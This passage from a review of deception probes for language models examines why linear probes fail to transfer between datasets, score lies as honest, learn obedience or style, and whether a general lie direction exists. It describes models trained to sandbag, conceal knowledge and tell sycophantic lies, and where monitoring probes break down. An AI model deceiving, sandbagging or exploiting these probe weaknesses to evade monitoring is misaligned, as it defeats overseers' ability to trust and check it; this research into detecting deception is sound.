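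Persona directions are more useful outside these controlled comparisons. On Llama's five prompted datasets, the 25-role direction averaged 0.899, while the instruction-pair probe at the same layer averaged 0.778. The 25-role direction also beat probes trained on a single dataset on Mistral and Gemma. On Qwen, it did worse than the single-dataset probes, and its ranking reversed on the false denials, where it scored 0.187.

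The researchers suspected that Qwen role-played poorly, since only 28% of its role-play replies were fully in character. New prompts raised that share to 69%, but the direction still did worse than ordinary probes, and the cause remains unknown.

Adding the persona and knowledge scores did not produce a general detector either. On eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, the sum averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30 entries, while an instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784.

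### Reversals in other transfer tests

Moustafa and colleagues found a similar reversal with different training lies. They trained probes on Mistral using examples from DolusChat, in which an assistant either repeats or contradicts information in its prompt. They then tested the probes on four of the benchmark's datasets. On the false denials, six kinds of probe trained on DolusChat scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at two-thirds of the model's depth. Probes trained on half of a target dataset and tested on its other half scored between 0.75 and 1.00 across the four datasets.

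Moustafa and colleagues call this "anti-transfer" and conclude that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is inverted when it falsely denies hazardous knowledge. But the results could occur without such an inversion. A probe trained on the target data can learn the wording of a denial as easily as deception, so its high score does not show that a usable signal of lying exists. A transferred probe's scores could reverse because denials resemble its honest training examples. Moustafa and colleagues also suspect that the gap between their simple training data and the benchmark's prompts contributed.

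In a 2026 replication of Apollo Research's experiments, some probes scored lies other than denials of knowledge as more honest than truths. The replication used five open-weight Llama and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and three of Apollo's datasets, which covered role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. Each model's probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but the average across 30 tests on other datasets was 0.468.

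Within that average, probes trained on role-play and tested on deliberate underperformance tended to rate lies as more honest than truths on all five models, with scores from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests average about 0.52, which is close to guessing.

The role-play dataset contains free-form dialogues and the underperformance dataset contains multiple-choice answers, so a probe may have learned a feature of style or format that has the opposite relation to lying in the other dataset. Even the 1-billion-parameter model separated the underperformance examples almost perfectly after training on them. Such a small model is unlikely to have a sophisticated representation of strategic underperformance, so superficial features of the answers probably helped separate the examples.

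Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Gemma 3 models scored at least 0.998 on clean text but collapsed when the style changed. Training on several styles restored the average to about 0.98, even on styles absent from the training data. In these tests, the signal was still present after the style changed, and the probes failed because their training text was too uniform.

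Honest text can also cause a reversal by scoring too high for deception. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, describes tests in which Apollo's probes often flagged harmless material, such as sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a deceptive line and a translator translating one. If the honest half of a dataset contains text like this and the lies are plain, short sentences, the honest half may well score higher.

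### Probes that learn obedience

Features other than wording can also be associated with truths in training and with lies in testing. In ordinary training examples, the true answer is usually also the one the model is supposed to give, so a probe can learn to detect either property. When the model is supposed to lie, the expected answer is false, and a probe that learned to detect expected answers can score the lie as more honest than the truth.

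Jayabahu built a game that isolates this. A prompt gives the model a secret number, either 0 or 1. The model should tell it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the other number:

| Listener | Secret number | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the secret number from the required answer, because they are always equal. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. At the last layer, these were 0.006 for the secret number and 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the secret number.

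The probe's reversal was therefore not evidence that the model had lost or hidden the truth. But the prompt stated the number, so the better probe may have read a retained copy of it. When Gemma had to work out the number by comparing two quantities, the ally-trained probe reversed only mildly, at 0.374 in one test, and the probe trained on both kinds of conversation still reached 1.000. Training the latter probe requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a new model may not have.

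Good results on honest conversations don't show whether a probe has this problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that had both classified new ally conversations perfectly. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

von Klinski and colleagues found the same weakness in published probes. In their formatting test, where only the wrong answer is obedient, every earlier probe except one scored between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.956, but it reversed on other tests. The largest training set did not help, since a probe trained on DolusChat's 129,776 replies scored 0.032.

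A comparison of two probes trained on different data suggests that obedience is the cause. An older probe, trained on plain true and false statements, scored 0.105 on the formatting test. The researchers' own probe, trained on similar statements plus questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, scored 1.000. The added questions also make the false answer more likely than the true one, but the older probe had already passed a separate test of likelihood. The new training set also included one extra topic, chemical symbols, which is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

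Obedience might also contribute to the reversal on hazardous questions. Safety training discourages models from helping with weapons, so a false denial may count as compliant behaviour, and a probe that confuses compliance with honesty would give it a low deception score. The instructed-deception dataset is evidence against this being the full explanation, because its lies also go along with what the prompt encourages, yet the layer-20 probe scores 0.95 on them. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the false denials would be a good test of this idea.

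### Text the model did not write, and the choice of layer

To test how learning from inserted sentences affects instruction-pair probes, Al Zami and colleagues trained a layer-40 probe on 3,285 of Llama's own lies and honest answers. The average score over the five prompted datasets rose from 0.778 to 0.878. The score on the false denials was almost unchanged at 0.935, and the score on the identically worded denials fell from 0.779 to 0.686. Training on the model's own text therefore seems to help in general, but not with this kind of lie. The general gain could also come from the choice of lies, because the new training set differed in which lies it contained as well as in who wrote them.

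This problem is more serious in the small-model replication. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the replies, and the five small models only read them. The labels describe whether the large model was being deceptive. A small model may not encode the relevant facts or represent the reply as a lie, so its probes had to rely on whatever information it extracted from the large model's text.

The choice of layer has a large effect that inserted text cannot explain. Al Zami and colleagues used the same recipe and the same inserted sentences at layers 20 and 40, but the AUROC on the false denials rose from 0.109 to 0.936. The reversal then appeared on insider trading, where the layer-40 probe scored 0.338. Moustafa and colleagues also saw a reversal appear at the deeper layer. Their logistic regression probe scored 0.64 on the harm-pressure choices at a fifth of Mistral's depth and 0.31 at two-thirds.

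In each of these comparisons, the sign of the cue changed even though the lies, and so the motives behind them, stayed the same. A reversal between two datasets at a single layer is therefore poor evidence that a difference in motive caused it.

Using several layers at once avoids having to pick one. Hollinsworth and colleagues train linear probes at six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. But the benefit may be small. When Al Zami and colleagues averaged the instruction-pair probe's scores over 16 layers, its mean AUROC rose only from 0.778 to 0.807. Kumar also concludes that the transfer failures in Gemma 3 come from the geometry of the representations rather than from reading the wrong layer. That conclusion is compatible with a shared signal that a single trained direction fails to isolate, as in the earlier two-feature example.

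### Doubtful labels and verified beliefs

Wrong labels can make a good probe appear inaccurate. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals check the answers that the harm-pressure choice dataset marks as correct. For Llama's replies, it disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies.

Suppose a share *a* of the labelled lies are really honest and a share *b* of the labelled honest replies are really lies. If the mislabelled replies are otherwise typical of their true group, then:

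measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If every disagreement were a wrong label, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.77. Such errors could explain why probes do poorly on the dataset, but not why a probe would score lies as more honest than truths, because random errors of this size move the AUROC towards 0.5 without crossing it.

The evidence of belief is better for the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. These include the models described earlier that hide their knowledge of the user's gender, as well as models that invent citations or underperform on maths questions in English. The researchers tested the models in new situations to check that they had not just memorised their responses. The models trained to underperform reasoned about doing so on 94% of maths questions unlike those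 in their training.

The table compares three detectors on lies that a prompt induced and on the lies of these trained models. All values are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
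| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Training seems to have caused at least some of the drop. When a prompt told an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, the probe on "Did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 85%, but it did worse on models trained to hide it. Another language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 82%. This comparison favours the model that read the reasoning, because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

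The median AUROCs fell but stayed above 0.5, unlike the scores on the hazardous questions. The honest replies used for comparison may explain the difference. Cooney and colleagues asked the gender models whether they knew the user's age or hair colour, and asked other models about hidden behaviours they did not have. An honest model should answer no to these questions, so the lies and the honest replies were both mostly denials. A probe that treats denials as honest would then have been unlikely to score the lies as more honest than the truths.

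## Probes matched to one kind of deception

If a probe trained on one kind of lie fails on others, one remedy is to train a separate probe for each kind. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemma 2 9B in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, and presented a later version of the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They conclude that organisations should decide which forms of deception worry them most and build probes for those.

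### Sixteen instruction pairs

The 16 kinds of deception come from the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a book on human performance. For each kind, Natarajan and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an honest and a deceptive instruction. For concealment, the honest instruction is to be open about the basis for claims, and the deceptive one is to hide how the model knows things or leave out relevant context. The rest of the method is standard.

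The probes were tested on ten datasets, five of them from the MASK benchmark. The others include the convincing game, instructed deception and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). The datasets range from 54 to more than 1,100 replies.

### How much the instruction matters

Before comparing kinds of deception, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, training facts, layer and tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explains. For the instruction pair, the share is:

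share = Σ *nᵢ* (*mᵢ* − *m*)² / Σ (AUROC − *m*)²

Here *mᵢ* is the average AUROC of the *nᵢ* probes trained with instruction pair *i*, *m* is the average AUROC of all the probes, and the lower sum runs over every probe. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

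Natarajan and colleagues infer that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement, but the figures don't establish this. The deceptive and honest training examples differ only in the instruction, so the instruction would very likely matter most whether the probes detect intent, obedience or something else.

The 2.5% also depends on which training facts they compared. They tried 12 sets, covering topics such as comparisons, causes and definitions, but nearly all consisted of short factual statements. A bigger change in the training data can have a bigger effect, as von Klinski and colleagues found when they added questions that required a wrong answer.

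### One probe for all datasets, or one for each

The main comparison is between three averages over the ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest-person and deceptive-person instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, the same for every dataset | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 probes, picked separately for each dataset | 0.797 |

The gain from picking a probe for each dataset is uneven. Natarajan and colleagues give these results for five of the ten:

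| Dataset | Standard probe | Best of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on lies about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The last three rows account for 58% of the total improvement. They are also why Natarajan and colleagues report a relative gain of 20.5%, although 0.797 is only 16% above 0.689. The 20.5% is apparently an average of the percentage gains on each dataset, including an 86% gain on known facts.

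The bigger problem is that the researchers picked the probes behind the 0.797 average after seeing the test results, whereas they chose the best single probe using 150 replies kept out of the test. Part of the 0.076 gap between the two averages therefore comes from this difference in how the probes were chosen.

Chance can produce some of this gap. On a dataset of about 200 replies, it moves a probe's AUROC by roughly 0.04 in either direction. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 0.07 above its true value. Errors correlated at 0.75, which is plausible for probes this similar, would halve this excess to between 0.03 and 0.04. Every dataset had at least one specialised probe that beat the standard one, but this means little, because with 16 probes it would be likely even if they were no better on average.

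Natarajan and colleagues showed that luck alone doesn't explain why some probes do better than others on a given dataset. They split each dataset in half at random, found the best of the 16 probes on one half, and checked how it ranked on the other. Over ten random splits per dataset, the chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance, and reached the top three 67% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

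The check gave its weakest result on doubling down on known facts, one of the datasets with the largest gains. The rankings in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20, so much of the rise from 0.565 to 0.727 may be due to chance. The check also needs labelled lies from the same dataset. It shows that someone who already has such lies can pick a good probe, but it doesn't test picking one because its name matches the kind of deception.

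### Lies under pressure about known facts

Prompts in the known-facts dataset pressure the model to deny something it knows about the world. When a lie was paired with an honest reply, the standard probe scored the lie higher in only 37 of 100 pairs. Another probe was trained on "pressure dishonesty", where the deceptive instruction is to give the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. That probe scored the lie higher in 70 of 100 pairs.

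Natarajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that makes Gemma a Boeing spokesperson. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the standard probe classes a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, while some specialised probes depend more on whether the answer is correct.

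That explanation doesn't favour a probe for pressure in particular. The probe that got the Boeing answer right was the one for overt lies, trained on an instruction to state the opposite of the truth. It also did much better than the standard probe on the whole dataset. If the pressure probe and the overt-lie probe both work because they track correctness, they improve on the standard probe by avoiding one of its faults, and a better general probe might avoid it too.

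The standard probe's AUROC of 0.374 is below the chance level of 0.5, so flipping the sign of its scores would give 0.626. Knowing to flip them requires labelled lies, but so did choosing the pressure probe. Specialisation improves AUROC by 0.071 over the flipped scores, compared with 0.323 over the original ones. Flipping the scores on this dataset alone would also raise the standard probe's mean AUROC across all ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.714, almost as high as the best single probe's.

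Even 0.697 is too low for most uses. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a probe at that level catches about 6% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Probes trained on part of a test dataset and scored on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These probes may have learned the wording or topic of each dataset, but the comparison shows that matching the instruction works much less well than matching the training data.

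### The argument for specialised detectors

The case for building many probes instead of one rests on four claims:

1. The instruction used in training largely determines what a probe detects.
2. Different kinds of deception look different in a model's activations.
3. A probe trained on an instruction for one kind detects that kind better than a general probe does.
4. Whoever deploys the probe knows which kind to expect.

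The variance figures support the claim about instructions, at least for probes trained on short facts. The claim that kinds of deception look different needs more care, because many of the 16 probes behave almost identically. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the probes' scores over all the test replies and sorted them into clusters:

| Probes | Correlations within the cluster |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84 to 0.97 |
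| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure dishonesty | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Counterfeit | – |

Seven control probes, for harmless behaviour such as joking, formed a separate cluster. The 16 instructions therefore seem to pick out only a few distinct signals. The correlations may overstate how similar the probes are, because they pool replies from ten very different datasets. Two probes that both score role-play above multiple-choice answers would correlate even if they flagged different role-play replies as lies.

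*In the Mind's Eye* describes a similar mixture in people. In a 1982 experiment by Daniel Druckman and colleagues, people who evaded a question behaved, overall, more like direct liars than like honest speakers. But the direct liars made more speech errors, relative to their own baseline, than the evaders. An observer could use some cues to detect both groups but would need others to tell them apart.

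Natarajan and colleagues made 16 synthetic datasets to test whether a matched probe has an advantage on its own kind of deception. In each, they told the model either to engage in one kind of deception or not to, using different wording from the training instructions. The matched probe ranked in the top three in 8 of the 16 datasets. This is a poor result for a probe designed to detect that kind of deception, though by chance it would have ranked that high in only three datasets. It beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16.

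Those 12 wins are weaker evidence for matching than they seem, because an unmatched probe might also have beaten the standard one. The matched probes for evasion, hoaxes and forgery all scored at least 0.989, but many other probes also did well on those datasets. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture, in part, a shared signal. The best evidence for matching comes from counterfeit deception, which has its own cluster. The matched probe greatly outperformed the standard one there.

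The synthetic tests and the training data both include instructions on how to deceive, so a probe could again succeed by recognising the instruction. Luikham's results suggest that this is a bigger problem for specialised probes than for general ones, since the probes that mostly failed on uninstructed lies were the ones for distinguishing fabrication from omission.

Moustafa and colleagues tested the matching claim differently, by training separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. On the convincing game, exaggeration was the best training type a fifth of the way through Mistral's layers, and fabrication was the best two-thirds of the way through. The lies were the same at both depths, so nobody could have chosen the best probe from the type of lie alone. Training on a mixture of all three types was not the best option on any dataset, which favours specialising. But they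 trained on only 1,000 examples and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Hopkins and colleagues found the same pattern in another type of detector, language models fine-tuned to answer whether a reply was a lie. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but performance levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Training on claims of being unable to handle text drawings helped with detecting deliberately weak chess moves, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Surface similarity predicted these results better than the researchers' categories did. A detector for one kind of lie may therefore work well, but the categories people use for lies do not reliably predict which lies it will detect.

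The specialised probes also need to be compared with a stronger general probe than the standard one. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a possible candidate, but they did not run it on the ten datasets here, and passing their tests does not guarantee good performance. On Gemma 4, an older probe passed all three tests for confounds almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Instead of specialising, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained general detectors on 28 families of falsehood and found that performance was still improving when they ran out of data.

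### Motives or methods

The 16 categories say little about whether a liar's motive changes the signal. Sorted by what the deceptive instruction specifies, they fall out roughly like this:

| The instruction specifies | Kinds of deception |
|---|---|
| A reason to deceive | White lie, backstab, pressure dishonesty |
| A way of deceiving | Exaggeration, evasion, bluff, concealment, pretense, trick, impersonation, counterfeit, forgery, partial truth, overt lie |
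| What the false claim is about | False alarm, hoax |

Only the white lie has a clear motive, which is to spare someone's feelings. In "backstab", the model is asked to say what the listener wants to hear, which could be flattery or manipulation. In "pressure dishonesty", the answer should be convenient, but it is not specified for whom.

The clusters don't follow this division. The three kinds that come closest to motives fall into three different clusters, and the white lie is grouped with forgery and evasion. Counterfeit and forgery are in different clusters, though both involve making up evidence.

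The categories were originally a classification of English words for deception. A National Research Council book describes a study in which 180 American students sorted 46 such terms by how similar they seemed. The book criticizes this method for ignoring context, since the word "disguise" covers both a costume for a party and one for a bank robbery. It recommends classifying the contexts along with the acts.

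The training sentences further weaken the link to motive. The deceptive white-lie instruction applies when the truth might disappoint someone, but the reply that follows is a statement about, for example, the size of the blue whale. Nobody's feelings are at stake, so the probe may learn little more than the effect of reading the words "white lie".

### Choosing a probe before the lie

A specialised probe is useful only if its user knows what kind of deception to expect. This is realistic in some cases, such as when a laboratory tests models for dangerous abilities and mainly fears that they will hide what they can do. The probes that did best on sandbagging were those trained on concealment, but the best of them reached only 0.657. With 16 labels to choose from, it is also easy to explain afterwards why whichever one does best makes sense, since "partial truth" or "evasion" would have seemed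 just as apt.

Natarajan and colleagues say their synthetic experiments suggest that someone who knows the kind of deception in advance could achieve the 0.797. A more direct test would give people a description of each of the ten datasets, have them choose a probe before seeing any scores, and compare the resulting average with the single probe's 0.721. If the average were no higher, an organisation would do better to use the single probe.

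Someone who does not know which kind of deception to expect could run all the probes and investigate whenever one flags a reply, but the false alarms add up. If 16 independent probes each flag 1% of honest replies, together they flag about 15%. One probe from each of the four clusters would flag about 4% in total, and fewer if the probes are correlated, because their false alarms would overlap. Keeping the total at 1% requires a stricter cut-off for every probe, so they would miss some of the lies they were specialised to catch.

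Moustafa and colleagues propose a gate that uses the activations to send each reply to the appropriate probe. The gate would have to identify the kind of deception, or at least the kind of situation, before anyone knows whether the reply is deceptive. It would also have to learn this from examples, so it could send a lie to the wrong probe if its designers had not foreseen the reason for the lie or the way it was told.

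## General and specific directions in the same model

Building a separate probe for each kind of deception makes most sense if models have no general sign of lying. Some researchers have treated poor transfer as evidence that they don't. The argument has two premises:

1. A probe trained on one kind of lie fails on another.
2. If the model had a direction that separated lies from truths in both kinds, training on the first kind would have found it.

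The argument that the model has no such direction fails because its second premise is false. Many directions usually separate a narrow set of examples, and training picks one that fits those examples, whether or not it works on others. If every training lie comes from a role-play, the probe may rely on features of role-play and give little weight to a weaker feature that all lies share. In the earlier example with two features, such a probe even reversed.

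Ying and colleagues reject the argument for this reason. They add that, conversely, good transfer doesn't show that a model has only one direction for truth.

To show that no general direction exists, researchers would have to search for one using many kinds of lie at once and fail to find it. Much of the evidence against a general detector doesn't meet this standard. Natarajan and colleagues recommend specialised probes, but their main comparison was between probes that each came from a single instruction pair. On Mistral, Moustafa and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48 for probes transferred to new datasets, and 0.93 for probes trained and tested within the same dataset. Mistral's activations therefore contain enough information to separate most of these lies from honest answers, though some of that information may concern only wording.

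### Ten datasets and one joint probe

Ying and colleagues ran that search, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with ten datasets:

| Dataset | Content |
|---|---|
| Definitional | Statements such as "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | Statements such as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" |
| Logical | Statements such as "99 < 100" |
| Fictional | Statements such as "Peter Pan can fly" |
| Ethical | Verdicts on whether a described action is wrong |
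| Sycophantic | Answers that the model changes to match the user's |
| Expectation-inverted | True and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest |
| Role-play, insider trading, underperformance | The model's own replies in three scenarios from earlier research |

The first five contain true and false statements, not lies. A language model wrote most of them and made the false versions in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name. This variety makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting negation.

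The sycophantic lies are the closest equivalent to the dinner guest's compliment. The researchers asked Llama multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, then asked again with the user's preferred answer and a biography describing the user as, for example, a physics professor at Stanford. Llama switched to the user's preferred answer 8.5% of the time. The researchers paired each changed answer with a case where the user preferred Llama's original answer. Llama agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement.

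However, the user contradicts Llama's original answer in every lie and in none of the honest examples. A probe trained on this dataset might therefore detect that the user is wrong, which would be true even if Llama had politely disagreed. Some of the changed answers may also not be lies, because a model that is 60% sure of its answer could reasonably defer to a professor. Llama did give in less often when it was more confident. The probe results were similar when the researchers kept only confident answers, and when they kept only correct ones.

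The main results, all from logistic regression at layer 33, were:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any of the five statement datasets | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted | The five statement datasets | About 0.28 |
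| All ten together | Each dataset | About as high as the best individual probe |

The 0.28 comes mostly from the labels, since this dataset counts true statements as lies. With its scores flipped, the probe would reach 0.72 on ordinary statements, so it seems to have learned part of the same truth direction with the opposite sign.

These labels also make the joint probe harder to interpret. It has to score false statements higher after an ordinary prompt and true ones higher after an instruction to be dishonest, which a direction for falsehood alone cannot do. A direction for whether a statement violates what the prompt calls for could do both, but such a violation isn't lying in the sense used here. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling each answer as correct or incorrect.

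The sycophantic lies are better evidence because their labels fit the definition of lying more closely. Probes trained on either sycophantic lies or ordinary falsehoods barely detect the other kind, yet a single direction separates both. Training on either kind alone did not find that direction, contrary to the second premise.

### Measuring the similarity of two probes

Probes trained on different tasks are often nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that they detect separate signals. The plain cosine between most of Ying and colleagues' probes was close to zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly, because plain cosine gives the many dimensions along which the activations hardly vary as much weight as the others.

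Their alternative weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. Let *C* be the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. For two probes *u* and *v*:

weighted cosine = (*u·Cv*) / √((*u·Cu*)(*v·Cv*))

Suppose two activations are uncorrelated, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. Let *u* be (1, 5) and *v* be (1, −5).

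- The plain cosine is (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite.
- The weighted cosine is (100 − 25) / (100 + 25) = 0.60, so they mostly agree.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same texts, because the variance of the scores *u·h* is *u·Cu* and the covariance of the two probes' scores is *u·Cv*.

Ying and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other for every pair of datasets, then compared the weighted cosine with the resulting AUROC. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (*R²* = 0.98), and the plain cosine for 56%.

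This is less of a discovery than the figure suggests, because the comparison uses a probe trained on the test dataset itself, and such probes separate lies from truths almost perfectly. Correlating another probe's scores with theirs is therefore nearly the same as correlating those scores with the correct labels, which already measures how well the other probe works. Al Zami and colleagues make this point after repeating the analysis on Llama's lies. The weighted cosine again did much better than the plain one (*R²* of 0.82 against 0.19), but correlating the probe's scores with the labels did better still (0.93).

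The measure is still a useful correction because it shows that two probes can look unrelated while producing nearly the same classifications. Researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples, since calculating it requires a probe trained on that kind.

### Removing directions one at a time

Joint training finds directions that work on many kinds of lie, but it doesn't reveal whether the model also has directions that work on only one. To find both, Ying and colleagues removed directions in stages:

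1. Train a probe on all the datasets together and scale its direction *v* to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every list of activations: new *h* = *h* − (*h·v*)*v*.
3. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat.
4. After removing the directions that work on all the datasets, do the same for those shared by smaller groups of datasets.
5. Train on one dataset at a time using the activations that are left.

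Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones because the activations no longer vary along them. The first general direction correctly classified 85% of the logical statements and 100% of the insider trading examples, with the other datasets in between. The next four general directions also did well on all the datasets. The directions found in the last step each did well on their own dataset but were close to chance on most others.

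A model can therefore have directions specific to definitions even though a probe trained on definitions scores 0.99 on empirical facts. The ordinary probe combines general and specific directions, and how well it transfers depends on how much weight it gives each.

In a second experiment, the researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. Each new probe still worked perfectly on the type it was trained on, but it transferred well to some of the remaining datasets and failed on others. This suggests that some directions are shared by several, but not all, kinds of truth. In a simple model the researchers fitted to these results, most of the shared structure came from directions common to three to six datasets.

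### How post-training affects sycophantic lies

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages and found that probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies better in the base models:

| Model | Base, AUROC | Assistant, AUROC |
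|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes' directions were also more alike in the base models. A third Llama model showed the same pattern, but two Qwen models showed it only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. Post-training seems to separate sycophantic lies from other falsehoods, at least in Llama models.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in the activations may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. That is plausible, but the change could also be a by-product of whatever makes assistants sycophantic. Testing the explanation would require altering the activations and measuring how often the model gives in to users.

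The comparison also limits what researchers can conclude about deception in general from a cue's transfer. How developers trained a model can affect whether a cue for plain falsehood also detects lies told to please, so a result for one assistant may not hold for its successor.

### Why specific directions steer better

A direction that detects lies may have no effect on what a model says. To check this, Ying and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer:

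preference = log *P*(correct) − log *P*(wrong)

They then shifted the model's activations along each direction in turn. The specific directions raised the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.05 on average, making it about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered the preference by 0.07. The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely but raised the wrong answer's likelihood more.

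One explanation is that the general direction is a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring the model but not for controlling it.

A simpler explanation may be that factual directions help with factual questions. The test questions are about facts, and so are most of the specific directions, whereas the general direction also has to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The effects are also small, and the model was not lying in any of these tests, so the tests don't show which direction would stop it from lying.

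### A general probe could be a sum of specific ones

The thermometer explanation leads to a serious objection to the joint probe, which is trained on every kind of lie. The probe might succeed by adding up unrelated signals, one for each kind.

Suppose there are ten kinds of lie, and each raises its own feature by six standard deviations and leaves the other nine unchanged. If the features are independent, a probe that adds up all ten has noise with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. Its *d* is then 6/3.2, or about 1.9, on every kind of lie, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.91. The probe would look like a universal detector even though the ten kinds have nothing in common, but it would score 0.50 on an eleventh kind that raised only a feature outside the sum.

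Ying and colleagues' data rule out the extreme version of this objection. If the ten datasets had nothing in common, a probe trained only on definitions could not score 0.99 on empirical facts. The five perpendicular general directions are further evidence against it. In the example, the weights of any direction perpendicular to the sum must add up to zero, so that direction would fail or reverse on at least one kind of lie. But if each kind had several features of its own, a model could contain several perpendicular sums that each detect every kind of lie.

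A milder version fits the data well. The joint probe may combine a direction that most falsehoods share with separate signals for sycophancy and for the inverted expectations. Ying and colleagues accept that general directions may be combinations of specific ones. They recommend training on data as varied as possible, but warn that the detector may still miss a new type of deception.

The difference between a shared signal and a sum of specific ones matters when a model lies for a reason that was not in the training data. For detecting known kinds of lie, a sum works as well as a shared signal if it ranks the lies correctly.

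### Four hypotheses about Gemma 3

Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* approaches the same problem by comparing four ways in which Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, might encode deception:

- along a single direction
- in a subspace, meaning a small set of directions
- in a cone, where lies are mixtures of several directions in positive amounts
- as a by-product of uncertainty about the next word

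Kumar rejects the first hypothesis because probes limited to one component of the activations scored only 0.61 to 0.80. Probes that could use five or more components recovered the signal, although no set stood out as a significant subspace. Kumar concludes that the signal consists of many weak features.

This shows that deception doesn't correspond to one component, but a single direction could still separate lies from truths. An ordinary linear probe uses a single direction, and such probes were almost perfect on clean text. A direction can combine many weak features, so deception can be "distributed" and still be detected along a single direction. Kumar's stronger evidence against one direction for all kinds of lie is that probes failed to transfer between datasets, but this evidence has the same gap described earlier.

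The hypothesis that these probes detect only uncertainty about the next word fails more clearly. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the influence of uncertainty lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Choosing which components to keep

If ordinary training makes a probe rely too much on features of one dataset, excluding those features might help it detect a signal shared across datasets. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes only on role-play lies, then tested them on deliberate underperformance and two insider-trading datasets.

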